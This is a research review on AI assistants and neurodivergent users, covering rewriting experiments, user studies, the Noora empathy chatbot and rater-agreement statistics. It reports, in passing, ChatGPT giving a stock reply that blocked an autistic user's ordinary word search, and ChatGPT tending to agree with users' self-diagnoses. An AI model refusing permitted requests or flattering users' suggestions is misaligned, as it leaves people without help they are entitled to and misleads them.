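Other models described the task instead of doing it. Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B produced text saying that a rewritten version would follow, or explaining how they would approach an autistic voice. The prompt had asked the models to save their work as a spreadsheet, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have caused some of the irrelevant text. They had already dropped three other models, two of them because they rarely produced usable rewrites. The remaining seven had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small compared with leading assistants, and the instructions may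 simply have been difficult for them.

Some of the gap could also reflect a sensible response to the instruction, given the sentences used. They came from a dataset built for detecting prejudice against autistic people, and one is a complaint to "Neurotypicals" about "how annoying that autistic person is". A neurotypical speaker could say this almost unchanged, but a model has to change more words to make it sound like an autistic person talking to other autistic people.

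Rizvi and colleagues argue that alignment must be responsible because the failures cluster by type of training, not by model size. But they attribute the empty outputs to one model, the invented content to another and the commentary to two, and these are too few models to establish a cluster. They also write that the distortion grows with the intensity of alignment, but they don't measure that intensity.

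The closest they had to a less aligned model was a pair of "uncensored" models called Dolphin. One of these, Dolphin Mistral, did write differently in the two voices, but it made up social scenes and grievances instead of rewriting the sentences. Loosening a model's restrictions did not give it a faithful autistic voice, which suggests that at least part of the problem has another cause.

The comparison the argument needs was possible for at least one of the seven models. Google has published a version of Gemma 3 4B from before it was trained on example answers or ratings, and Elle used it in the dialect experiments. A model at that stage follows instructions poorly, so asking it to rewrite sentences might produce even more failures. Researchers could instead measure the probability each version of Gemma assigns to the same sentences by autistic and non-autistic writers, which requires no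 instructions.

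## What do neurodivergent users want, and which norms are worth keeping?

If neurodivergent users like the same answers as everyone else, assistants' standards for good communication do them little harm, whether those standards came from ratings or from earlier text. The obvious test is to have neurodivergent and neurotypical people rate the same AI answers. We know of no such comparison from 2026 or earlier, though one may exist.

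Some studies recruited autistic participants but addressed a different question. In *Using natural language processing to support digital communication*, Algahtani (2026) recruited 16 autistic people and 16 neurotypical conversation partners to try out a communication aid. *Reimagining Support* (2025) surveyed 200 autistic adults about using AI to cope with negative self-talk. Most of the evidence on what neurodivergent people want from an assistant comes from one small experiment and several thousand online posts, with no neurotypical group for comparison.

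### Eleven autistic workers and a job coach

In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) asked 11 autistic adults to bring questions about their working lives to two chatbots. Paprika ran on GPT-4, while Pepper was really a graduate student who had taken advice on supporting neurodivergent colleagues. The researchers told participants that both were automated so that nobody would hold back criticism to spare a person's feelings. Each participant talked with each chatbot twice, for up to ten minutes each time.

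Nine of the 11 participants preferred Paprika to Pepper. On a scale from 1 to 7, Paprika averaged higher for helpfulness (5.75 to 4.20), understanding the participant (6.05 to 4.75) and dependability (5.55 to 4.40). Speed and length don't seem to explain the difference. With the first six participants, Paprika answered slightly faster and averaged 205 words to Pepper's 153. For the other five, the researchers slowed Paprika down and kept its answers close to Pepper's usual length, and the gap in helpfulness grew from 1.0 to 2.2 points.

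Nine participants liked Paprika's formatting, especially its numbered steps and bullet points. Four liked its conversational tone, including openings such as "Certainly!", which one of them called "awfully earnest". Structured formatting was also among the traits most strongly associated with winning in the Chatbot Arena votes that Findeis and colleagues analysed. GPT-4 had been through preference tuning on pooled ratings, and it suited most of the autistic people who tried it in this study.

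The result is weaker evidence about autistic people in general, because nine of the participants were women, most had degrees and none was non-speaking. Pepper was also only one person, and a better adviser might have won.

The participants didn't all want the same thing, either. Three sometimes found Paprika's longer answers overwhelming, though two of them still preferred to have the detail. Pepper often asked follow-up questions before giving advice, which seven participants found off-putting. Paprika usually guessed at the context and answered at once, which worried four participants because the advice might not fit their situation. Two participants had both complaints.

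Jang and colleagues then showed the conversations to a counsellor who coaches neurodivergent people for work. She was satisfied with Pepper's replies. She thought that much of Paprika's advice matched her own, and called its suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "perfect". But she found faults that seem to have bothered few participants.

Paprika's advice to one person started with being approachable. The counsellor pointed out that neurotypical people take this to mean things like making eye contact and laughing at jokes, and that an autistic reader might find the word unclear and eye contact hard. Paprika also advised embracing one's unique qualities, which in her experience had got many autistic people into trouble. She thought Paprika's advice was too optimistic as well, because it explained how to ask a supervisor for adjustments but didn't prepare the user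 for a refusal.

Only two participants had told the chatbot, Paprika, that they were autistic. Jang and colleagues report that it gave neurotypical advice less often after that but did not stop. In one exchange it suggested telling the employer about the diagnosis, which can be risky.

The researchers present the disagreement as a version of the dispute between the medical and social models. In their view, job coaching leans towards helping clients conform, while the participants wanted support from something that understood them. The counsellor's comments fit this account only loosely. Critics of the medical model would share her complaint about eye contact, and her complaint about "unique qualities" was about how employers behave. Mostly she doubted that the advice would work, and nobody followed the participants back to work to see whether she was right.

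Autistic people preferred the adviser with the neurotypical assumptions, which is awkward for anyone collecting ratings. People who rate advice before trying it can judge whether it is clear and kind, but not what will happen when they follow it. Autistic raters would not necessarily have marked this advice down.

### What people say in online communities

In *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, Carik, Ping and colleagues (2024) coded 1,653 posts, comments and replies about AI from Reddit communities for people with autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety. The entries date from November 2022 to January 2024, so most describe early versions of ChatGPT. The main uses and complaints differed considerably between the communities.

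| Community | Most discussed use | Share of entries | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | Communicating with other people | 35% | Answers lack the user's own voice |
| Social anxiety | Emotional well-being | 34% | Answers lack the user's own voice |
| ADHD | Work and productivity | 26% | Prompts are hard to get right |
| Dyslexia | Learning | 20% | Everything depends on text |

Many dyslexic users cared much less about the tone of an answer than about having to read it. One asked for speech instead of text, and another had built a tool that added speech. Changing whether raters prefer warm or blunt wording would not help these users much.

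Some users did complain that ChatGPT was too neurotypical. One person with ADHD needed many rounds of prompting to get an answer that reflected their way of thinking. Another user blamed the text the models had learned from, most of it written by the neurotypical majority. By that explanation, the problem began before anyone rated the models' answers.

But such complaints were rare. Complaints of every kind made up less than a tenth of the entries, and these were about 17% of the complaints in the autism entries and 20% in the ADHD entries. They therefore made up between 1% and 2% of all entries for each of those conditions, or only a handful of comments, and there were almost none for dyslexia or social anxiety. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* cites Carik and colleagues when it describes overly neurotypical answers as a frequent problem, but these counts are too low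 to support that description.

The counts could also be too low. About half the complaints in the ADHD entries were about prompts that didn't work, and one person wondered whether their own wording was to blame. Someone whose way of asking doesn't suit the assistant may well conclude they are bad at asking. People who had given up on ChatGPT also had less reason to post about it.

The workarounds show more precisely what people wanted. An autistic user found a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a life coach and keep asking detailed questions. Being questioned made this person's mind go blank, so they rewrote the prompt and shared the new version. Another built a custom chatbot that explained any hidden meaning in an employer's instructions. Someone with ADHD shared a prompt that listed the day's tasks with the easiest first, to build momentum.

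One complaint contradicted the idea that assistants are too medical. An autistic user who often used ChatGPT to search for words occasionally got a stock reply about how inappropriate it was to discuss autism in certain ways. The rule behind it was probably meant to protect autistic people from prejudice, but it got in this user's way. They found it frustrating, though they thought it might be wise.

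### Masking with an assistant's help

The poster *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* draws on 3,984 posts about autism and ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. One user was relieved not to have to mask with an AI, because it wouldn't take offence at a matter-of-fact reply. Others used ChatGPT to mask more thoroughly with other people. The user in the poster's title added padding to blunt messages "to sound less like an AI".

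The same person can want an assistant to speak plainly to them and to write softly to their boss. A developer who asked users only which answers they liked to receive would learn little about the emails they wanted to send.

Neurodivergent people do face pressure to soften their writing. Jang and colleagues reproduce a social media post in which someone complains that an email is obviously AI-written, lacks warmth and should come from a human. The sender replies, "It's not an AI. I'm just Autistic."

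For some people, the help became a problem. One user found ChatGPT so useful for emails that they could no longer send one without it. They felt that algorithms were interacting with people through them, and called it the "ultimate masking". In the Reddit entries, autistic people complained that ChatGPT's writing lacked their own voice roughly two and a half times as often as they complained about neurotypical bias.

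Carik and colleagues cite research linking frequent masking to depression, anxiety and burnout. They worry that assistants may encourage masking, but did not measure whether this happens. The link between masking and poor mental health is hard to interpret, since people in hostile workplaces probably both mask more and feel worse. Masking with an assistant's help may also affect people differently from masking unaided. Some users said the assistant spared them an exhausting effort, while others thought it was weakening their skills. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* tests an instruction against encouraging masking, but someone who wants help with a difficult email could find that instruction as frustrating as the rule about negative language.

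A few people don't want this kind of help. Some autistic users in the poster objected to AI on ethical grounds, and one had stopped using it because of its effects on society and the environment. Ratings collected from users will leave these people out.

### The case for majority conventions

When a user hasn't said how they like to be spoken to, an assistant has to choose a style, and the one most people prefer will disappoint the fewest. Suppose nine users in ten prefer a warm answer and one prefers a plain one. If harms add up, warmth is the better single default unless it harms each user in the minority more than nine times as much as plainness would harm each of the others. The harm is probably not that large for a user who merely finds sympathy tedious.

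Users also often ask for help following conventions. Conveying the right tone was the most common use in the largest category of autism entries, and it made up about 14% of all autism entries. One autistic user wrote that ChatGPT's professional emails followed subtle rules that neurotypical people seem to just know. This user would be worse off with an assistant that couldn't follow those rules. A dyslexic user was impatient with the idea of preserving a student's voice, and asked what use a voice was if it was full of errors.

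This kind of help may also reduce distress. Algahtani's communication aid interpreted a message's mood and intent, and simplified difficult situations. Over eight weeks, participants' communication clarity rose from 3.12 to 3.89 and their anxiety fell by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The study was a small feasibility study, and Algahtani describes the results as associations.

Courtesy benefits neurodivergent people too. One person with ADHD in the Reddit entries used ChatGPT to cope with rejection-sensitive dysphoria, an intense distress at feeling rejected. A curt reply could hurt this person more than most neurotypical readers. The rule against discouraging people, which GPT-4o applied to some blunt replies, also protects readers like this one.

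Some autistic users had also asked ChatGPT to take them through the criteria for an autism diagnosis, and one came away certain of being autistic. Others warned that ChatGPT is a poor way to confirm a diagnosis because it tends to agree with whatever users suggest. The criteria describe autism in terms of deficits, but someone who asks about them needs to know what they are. An assistant can explain them without taking a medical view of atypical expression, as it would if it treated a plain email as a symptom.

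Medical answers can also show empathy. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* compared replies to questions from autistic patients in China. On average, evaluators scored ChatGPT's replies 3.64 for empathy and physicians' replies 3.13. The Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot scored 3.11, about the same as the physicians, so the advantage did not extend to chatbots in general.

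### Who has to adapt?

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object to treating the majority's style as correct. An assistant can start from that style by default, but if it treats the style as the standard, anyone who writes differently has something to fix, and those who find the style hardest to produce have the most to fix.

All 11 workers in the study by Jang and colleagues had trouble getting clear instructions at work and met with disapproval when they asked for more. One said that asking for specifics made her look as if she needed "hand-holding", when what she needed was a better description of the task. A 50-year-old participant with 28 years of work experience still thought she was the common factor in every misunderstanding.

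Experiences like these make requests for softer emails harder to interpret. People may ask because they agree with the convention, or because others punish them when they ignore it. Five of the 11 said they had nobody to ask for advice on communicating at work, which must partly explain their enthusiasm for a chatbot. Their requests are still genuine, and an assistant that refused would leave them to face the consequences alone, but it would be wrong to count those requests as endorsements of the norm.

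The people a default doesn't suit are the ones who have to change it, and some of them find this unusually difficult. This also weakens the argument that users can simply override a default. Typing "just the steps, please" is easy for someone who knows what they want and can say so, but other people struggle to write prompts that work, as some of the ADHD entries show.

Some critics propose different conventions. The Work Inclusion Project's *12 Rules for Autistic-friendly Communication* (2022) asks for language that is "clear, literal, unambiguous, and consistent" and doesn't rely on reading between the lines. This would help many other people, including those reading in a second language. Another rule is that communication should not be conditional on the comfort of non-autistic people. That is harder to defend in general, because a reader with rejection-sensitive dysphoria may not be autistic,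 and their comfort matters too.

*NeuroBridge* (2025) argues that most language-model tools for communication support encourage people to adapt to dominant norms, and so reinforce a view of disability as a deficit. Its tool instead uses a language model to help neurotypical people understand autistic forms of expression and how their own behaviour affects a conversation.

Both sides of this argument can agree that an email should say what the writer needs and shouldn't insult the reader. They disagree about greetings, apologies, cheerful sign-offs and hints, and about whether leaving them out shows that something is wrong with the writer.

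### "Make this email sound normal"

A user in the 2026 poster described a case much like asking an assistant to make an email sound normal. The user's draft told a colleague that the writer had made contact three times in a week, had heard only something vague about "later", and now had furious users. ChatGPT's version said that the writer's part of the system was working correctly with the input it received and the colleague would need to take the lead on fixing the problem.

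The new version is calmer and still makes clear who has to act, so the colleague may well respond sooner. But the part the user quotes no longer mentions the three earlier messages. If the dispute went to a manager, those messages would be the most useful fact in the email, and they are the sort of thing the job coach wanted workers to keep on record.

The trade-off is easier to see in a shorter email, such as "This figure is wrong. Send the correct one." An assistant could change it to "This figure is wrong. Could you send the correct one, please?", which is more polite and just as informative. It could also write, "I was just wondering if there might be a small issue with one of the figures." The convention makes this version less effective, because a literal-minded colleague could reasonably agree that there might be an issue and do nothing.

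So the assistant should make the change the user asked for and keep the facts and the request. It shouldn't lecture the user about masking, because the user hasn't mentioned autism and may be writing in a second language. Even an autistic user has the right to choose to fit in on a given day.

The critics' argument applies more to what the assistant says about the original email. "Your email was rude" faults the writer. The assistant could instead say that some readers take a short request as a sign of annoyance, which describes readers and gives the user a reason to soften this email but leave the next one unchanged.

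A rater would be right to prefer the softened email here. But many such ratings could do some harm if they trained the reward model to score softer text higher regardless of what the user asked for.

### A chatbot that scores empathy

Noora, a Stanford University chatbot, teaches the convention directly. In Koegel, Ponder and colleagues' *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*, autistic people used it to practise replying to remarks such as "My current job is too stressful." They first said whether the remark was positive, neutral or negative, then typed or spoke a reply. GPT-4 marked the reply as right or wrong and explained why. Participants saw confetti after a right answer and a better answer written by the research team after a wrong one.

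The trial had 30 participants aged 11 to 35, all of whom had given supportive replies no more than 60% of the time in a test conversation. Half used Noora for about four weeks and half waited. Before and after this period, each participant had a 20-minute video call with a specialist who made at least five remarks that invited a supportive reply. The Noora group's success rate rose from 17% to 51%, while the waiting group's went from 29% to 31%.

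That is a large difference, and the person on the call almost never knew who had used Noora. But the trial was small, and a technical fault led the researchers to remove the first ten people assigned to Noora and add ten others, so the final groups were not strictly random. The paper also gives the average gain as 37.67 percentage points, although the averages before and after are about 34 points apart.

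Some of what Noora taught is worth knowing by almost anyone's standards. The researchers' examples of a bad reply to "I had the worst day today" include "Cool!" and a remark about going to the library, both of which ignore what the other person has just said. Another example, "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal", could easily hurt someone. The standard wasn't especially strict, since "Bummer" counted as a good reply.

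Noora, the AI judge, was sometimes stricter than the people who built it. One participant answered Noora's message about feeling stressed with "Sorry to hear that. Me too." Noora marked this wrong because "Me too" moved the focus to the speaker. Two human graders accepted the reply, which expresses sympathy and then says that the speaker knows the feeling. Another participant, asked to suggest relaxing music, said that they loved classical music. Noora's feedback called for specific composers or artists, which the graders thought unreasonable.

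The human graders agreed with Noora's verdicts on 85% of 300 sampled replies. They could see its feedback as they scored, which may have raised the figure. Even so, they rejected about one verdict in seven, and a learner who takes feedback literally may have no way to tell which ones.

Noora's explanations also drew conclusions about users' character. When someone answered the remark about a stressful job with "Well mine isn't", Noora told them that they seemed not to care. The reply is unhelpful, but an awkward sentence is weak evidence of indifference. Stanford's publicity went further. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) describes a trial that measured whether people said supportive things, but its headline implies that they had lacked empathy. That implication is much closer to a medical view than a preference for polite emails is.

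*Noora*, an essay from Autism Answers Back written from an autistic standpoint, objects to that headline and to the one-sided design. It points out that the trial didn't measure whether participants were less lonely afterwards or better understood by the people they talked to. The researchers did ask how confident participants felt about responding to other people's good or bad news. The number who felt confident or very confident rose from seven to nine out of 15 in the Noora group and fell from six to four in the waiting group. These changes are small next to the rise in test scores.

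Defenders of the chatbot Noora usually say that it serves people who wanted help. Dolan (2026), in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*, reports that the developers built it for people who had asked for support, and that 67% of the trial's users enjoyed it. Twenty autistic people had tried an earlier version and suggested changes. In a second study, three autistic interns at a hospital gave more supportive replies to their job coaches after practising with Noora. Such replies can matter when an employer decides whom to keep.

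This defence is fairly strong for the adults but weaker for an 11-year-old, whose parents may be the ones who want the change. The researchers did, however, turn away two adolescents who didn't agree to take part. The defence also doesn't justify the particular answers Noora taught, because someone can ask to learn what colleagues expect without accepting that "Me too" is a mistake.

Autism Answers Back suggests a version in which autistic people write the model answers, users choose which style to practise, and neurotypical people get training as well. The first two changes would take little work, since the research team wrote the existing model answers by hand. The third would need a different kind of trial, one that tests whether the neurotypical person has learned to hear "Me too" as sympathy.

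## Can neurodivergent raters be included without losing signal?

A developer who wants ratings to reflect neurodivergent judgement could start by hiring more neurodivergent raters. A more varied group will probably disagree more, and developers often discard or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. But disagreement reduces the signal only when it is haphazard, and raters can also disagree because they hold consistent but different views.

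### What agreement measures

Two raters sometimes choose the same answer by luck, so the raw rate of agreement overstates how reliable they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters make identical choices, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but is calculated from disagreement. It can handle missing ratings, and on a five-point scale it can count a one-point difference as less serious than a four-point difference.

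Suppose two raters compare many pairs of answers, each with one warm and one plain answer placed randomly on the left or right. Each rater independently picks the warm answer 90% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the pairs. Each also picks the left-hand answer half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64, which most researchers would consider good. A third rater picks the plain answer 90% of the time. This rater is as consistent as the other two but has a kappa of −0.64 with each.

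A developer who screened raters for agreement would drop the third one, even though all three would prove equally reliable if shown the same pairs twice. The first two raters' high kappa also falls to 0 if the developer records the choices as "warm" or "plain" instead of "left" or "right". Chance agreement between them is then 82%, so their shared taste explains all of their agreement.

High agreement can hide other faults too. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models rated social media comments on ten questions about hate speech. Agreement on the question about violence was fairly high (alpha = 0.758), but its five possible answers did not work as an ordered scale for the models, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a worse comment.

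Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which treats each rating as the combined result of the comment, the question, the answer scale and the rater's general severity. If a rater is strict about everything, the model estimates that strictness and allows for it. The model works less well for a rater who ranks the answers in a different order. That rater would show up as a poor fit, which researchers in this tradition investigate instead of adjusting the model to remove it.

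### Six people and several ways of labelling

No one seems to have measured how consistently neurodivergent people rate AI answers. The closest study is *From Granular Grief to Binary Belief* (Rizvi, Morales-Flores and colleagues, 2025). Six annotators (people who label text), four of them neurodivergent, looked for hostility to autistic people in sentences from Twitter and Reddit. An autistic researcher led the study. All six annotators had training on autism, and after each round they discussed the sentences they had disagreed on.

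In the first round, raters sorted sentences into explicitly ableist, implicitly ableist and not ableist. Their agreement was about −0.3, which is worse than chance. Adding a category for unrelated sentences raised it to about 0.2. Separating hostility to autistic people from ableism in general made little difference. Agreement became moderate after the researchers dropped the distinction between explicit and implicit hostility and asked only about hostility to autistic people.

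The researchers also showed annotators two sentences and asked which was more ableist. This took twice as long as labelling on a scale and produced the lowest agreement between pairs of annotators. Yes-or-no labels produced the highest agreement overall.

Developers usually collect preference ratings by asking people to compare answers. If comparisons are hard to make consistently, a developer could blame unusual raters for noise that comes from the format. Asking a yes-or-no question about each answer, such as whether it talks down to the user, might produce more consistent ratings from the same people.

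When raters compare two answers, they can also consider things that they leave out when judging each answer separately. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed two sets of notes on ableist sentences, one written by a person and one by an AI. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both sets about equally, at an average of 72.3%. When asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the person's. The paper attributes the AI's lead to the style and structure of its notes. A norm about expression could affect ratings of AI answers in the same way, even among raters who agree about the substance.

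The study can't settle whether comparisons are a bad format for preference ratings, because it had only six annotators and they did a different task. The question of which of two sentences is more ableist has no good answer if neither is, whereas one of two AI answers is usually at least slightly better. The annotators also tried the schemes in a fixed order, so practice and discussion, as well as the simpler labels, could have raised agreement. The researchers did not compare the four neurodivergent annotators with the other two.

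The discussions also make agreement harder to interpret. After one of them, the annotators changed their label for a clinical sentence that called autistic children's responses "atypical". They moved it from implicitly to explicitly ableist. They may have come to understand the sentence better or adopted one another's opinions, and agreement would rise either way. They were also less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" when they worked as a group. A developer who wants independent judgements should therefore record them before raters talk to each other.

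### Nine volunteers and 2,400 sentences

*AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset built by the same research group. Nine undergraduate volunteers, at least three of them neurodivergent, labelled 2,400 sentences from Reddit. Three people judged each sentence, with the neighbouring sentences as context. By majority vote, they labelled about 10% of the sentences ableist.

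The nine annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, although they had all attended the same orientation on the medical model and the neurodiversity view. The researchers examined 100 of the most disputed sentences and found medical-model language or stereotypes in 48. One difficult sentence said that, autism or not, "you still have to learn basic etiquette". An annotator noted that the writer expected autistic people to learn neurotypical manners and expected nothing in return, but another reader could take the sentence as ordinary advice. Raters would disagree in the same way about an AI assistant that gave this advice.

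How often annotators agree with themselves is a better guide to signal. In pilot work, their average self-agreement was −0.06, no better than chance. The paper reports a corresponding figure of 0.21 for the finished dataset, about as low as the agreement between different annotators. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but annotators' own inconsistency could explain much of the disagreement between them. Some of that inconsistency may come from learning, since annotators could revise earlier labels as their understanding of ableism changed.

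Rizvi and colleagues also report that annotators who took longer to finish agreed less with the others (a correlation of −0.64). They infer that the orientation helped most while it was fresh. If so, some of the agreement came from a standard the researchers had just taught. The evidence is uncertain because the p-value they report fits a sample of 15, but there were only nine annotators.

Four small open models did much worse than the people. Their average kappa with the human labels was 0.091. Yet two of them, Gemma 2 and Mistral, had a kappa of 0.34 with each other, higher than the kappa among the human annotators. The models apparently tended to react to negative words. Where the annotators were unanimous and the models disagreed with them, Llama 3 labelled 42 sentences as ableist that no annotator had. The other models made the same mistake on at least 74% of these. In 29 of the 42,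 members of the autistic community were talking among themselves. One writer, for example, was objecting to an organisation's view that autistic people are "broken".

If a developer checked one AI judge only against another, the two could therefore agree more than people do and still produce labels that the people would reject. These models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the larger models that developers use as judges.

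### Should some raters count for more?

A later paper, *Annotator Positionality as Signal* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2026), proposes giving more weight to annotators who are closer to the autistic community. The annotators took the Autism-Spectrum Quotient (AQ), a 50-item questionnaire about autistic traits; a questionnaire about attitudes to autistic people; and a reaction-time test for associations between autism and unpleasant words. The researchers rescaled the results, averaged them into a "trust score" for each person, and divided each score by the average for that person's team of three.

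The resulting weights ranged from 0.881 to 1.168, too similar to change a vote among three people. The weights in a team add up to 3, so one side needs more than 1.5 to win. No single annotator has that much, so two annotators always outvote the third, as they would without weights.

Rizvi and colleagues nevertheless report that weighting lowered the models' agreement with the human labels. The drop averaged 0.012 across 56 combinations of model and prompt and was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Since the weights can't overturn a complete set of yes-or-no votes, the drop probably reflects how the calculation treats missing or uncertain labels. The researchers say it is small and does not change which models do best.

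They also tried each test alone. Weighting by autistic traits made no significant difference. Weighting by stated acceptance of autistic people made the labels more lenient, because the most accepting annotators called fewer sentences ableist. Weighting by the reaction-time test made them stricter. The researchers treat the stricter standard as an improvement, but the two attitude tests shifted the labels in opposite directions, and stricter labels are not necessarily more accurate.

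If a developer gives more weight to raters who score as accepting of autism, the ratings will tend to reflect that acceptance, so the weighting partly determines the result. The best defence of this weighting is that counting all raters equally is also a choice. The attitude questionnaire includes the statement that people with autism should not have children, and few people would want someone who agreed with that to help define ableism.

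That defence works reasonably well for detecting prejudice but less well for preference ratings, which are supposed to record what different people want. A developer who selected raters because they rejected the medical model could not then use their ratings as evidence that neurodivergent people reject it. The developer would learn more by recruiting people by neurotype, recording their attitudes separately and reporting the results with and without weights.

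Trait scores could exaggerate how much autistic people and others disagree about tone. One AQ item says that other people often call the respondent's remarks impolite when the respondent thinks they are polite, so raters with high scores are more likely to have broken norms of politeness. Autistic people who mask successfully might score lower and count for less. Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests they used come from the medical model.

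Ordinary quality checks would have dealt with the clearest problem with these labels. In the group with the most bias, agreement was almost exactly at chance, largely because one annotator gave 99.3% of the sentences a non-neutral label. Everyone else did so for between 28% and 44% of sentences. A developer could identify this annotator from the labels alone, without testing anyone's attitudes.

Autistic annotators also disagree with each other. The three with high AQ scores gave the same label 73.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.208, because most sentences were plainly not ableist and so chance agreement was about 67%. In the rewriting study, two autistic annotators differed on three of the 15 sentences they discussed. To test whether small models recognise ableism, Rizvi and colleagues had two autistic graduate students discuss their disagreements, then kept only the 283 sentences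 on which both fully agreed. This gives a clear standard for scoring models but leaves out the sentences on which autistic people disagree.

### How many raters would it take?

Suppose neurodivergent raters choose plain answers 70% of the time and neurotypical raters choose them 50% of the time. A developer would need about 90 independent ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

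Several ratings from one person are not independent, because someone who liked the last plain answer will probably like the next one. Statisticians allow for this by calculating how many independent ratings a set is worth:

independent equivalent = (raters × ratings each) / (1 + (ratings each − 1) × correlation)

The correlation measures how much more alike two ratings are when they come from the same person. In a group that picks the plain answer half the time, even a correlation of 0.1 means that individuals typically differ from the group's average by about 16 percentage points.

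| Raters in the group | Ratings from each | Total ratings | Worth this many independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | 90 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 94 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 92 |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 90 |

Four people can never supply more than the equivalent of 40 independent ratings, however many they give. That limit is the number of raters divided by the correlation between ratings from the same person. Extra ratings describe those four people more precisely but add almost nothing about anyone else. With 20 people, 160 ratings are enough.

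The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.1. At 0.02, four raters could provide the equivalent of up to 200 independent ratings. Detecting a smaller difference between the groups would take far more people. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 independent ratings per group, which requires at least 39 raters per group if the correlation is 0.1. A developer who wanted separate results for autistic people, people with ADHD and dyslexic people would need a full sample of each.

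By this standard, the labelling studies were much too small to show how neurodivergent raters differ from others, since one had four neurodivergent annotators and the other may have had only three. OpenAI's early pool of contractors was probably too small as well.

Large datasets can have the same weakness. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human ratings of open-ended AI answers, with 25 scores for each answer in its scoring task. If 3% of the raters had ADHD and the researchers assigned them at random, nearly half of those answers would have no score from anyone with ADHD.

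*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports a similar limit. On MT-Bench, a set of questions for testing assistants, a single AI judge's reliability never rose above 0.600, however many questions the researchers added. Reaching their target of 0.8 with 30 questions took 25 judges. A developer who replaces a varied group of raters with one AI judge would run into the same kind of limit.

Analyses that ignore who gave each rating can also underestimate how many raters a study needs. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for AI conversations. On one measure of error, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked each rater across items. Giving separate teams separate batches of items added more variation. *AUTALIC* used three teams in this way, so a difference between teams could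 come from the people or the sentences. A study of preference ratings should show neurodivergent and neurotypical raters the same answers.

Samples of this size are practical. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) had listeners compare computer-generated speech in Indian languages and found that the ranking of systems usually stabilized with 100 to 200 raters. The study of ableist comments recruited more than twice as many autistic people as the 20 raters in the example.

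### Recruiting people without exposing them

How a developer recruits neurodivergent raters will affect the ratings they give. *AUTALIC* recruited through academic groups and offered mentoring and a share of the authorship. Some volunteers joined because they cared about how AI treats autistic people. Their concern probably helped with a tedious and upsetting task, but people who care that much may object to medical language more often than other autistic people do. An advertisement for "neurodivergent raters" would attract similar volunteers. A developer could also invite people from an existing pool to answer an optional question about neurodivergence, then compare the two groups.

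The developer also has to decide who counts as neurodivergent. Requiring a diagnosis excludes neurodivergent people whose doctors failed to diagnose them. Accepting self-description includes them, along with some people who may be mistaken. An AQ threshold is easy to apply but selects for particular traits. Recording both diagnosis and self-description would at least let researchers check whether the choice between them changes the results.

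Screening can exclude the neurodivergent raters a developer set out to recruit if it tests agreement with the developer's own researchers, as OpenAI's early screening did. Showing raters the same pair of responses twice and asking questions with factual answers would catch careless raters without requiring them to share the researchers' preferences.

Working conditions matter too. *AUTALIC*'s annotators could work at their own pace, revise earlier labels and consult a glossary of 34 terms they had helped write. In the labelling-scheme study, annotators asked to be able to change their labels. These arrangements would help most raters, and nobody would have to disclose a diagnosis to use them.

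Disclosure is harder to arrange. Rizvi and colleagues anonymised the labels and did not publish individual identity details, because in a group of nine volunteers, saying which annotators were autistic could have identified them. As a result, outside researchers can't use the published labels to check whether the neurodivergent annotators judged differently.

Pseudonyms, which PRISM used, protect people in a large sample much better than they would protect the only autistic person in a team of nine. A company could have an outside organisation keep the record linking names to ratings, and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. Some raters would still not disclose, especially if they mask at work and the company asking also decides whether to give them more work. The number who disclose is therefore best treated as a minimum count of neurodivergent raters.

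Another option is to ask raters to explain their judgements. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) invited 30 crowd workers to reflect on how their social position affected their ratings, then interviewed five of them. A rater could answer that long sympathetic openings are tiring to read, without naming a condition. But a few candid sentences can reveal more than a ticked box, so the answers would need the same protection as a diagnosis.

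### Does a person's group predict their ratings?

Recruiting by group helps most if members of the group tend to judge alike. The evidence from other groups is mixed. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trained language models to predict individuals' ratings, found that demographics had less influence than one might expect. It cites other researchers with similar results, who found that attitudes directly related to the task mattered more. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier model that did better than using the text alone but gained nothing from demographics.

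Other teams have found that demographics help models predict ratings. *Beyond Demographics* points out that some of these teams compared their models only with one that used the text, not with one that also used the rater's identity. A person's age or gender may add little once a model has their earlier ratings.

A real difference between groups can also be a poor guide to individuals. Orlikowski and colleagues called this "the ecological fallacy in annotation" in the title of a 2023 paper, which *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) cites. In the invented example, neurodivergent raters choose the plain answer 70% of the time. A developer who assumed that all of them wanted plain answers would be wrong about the other 30% of their choices.

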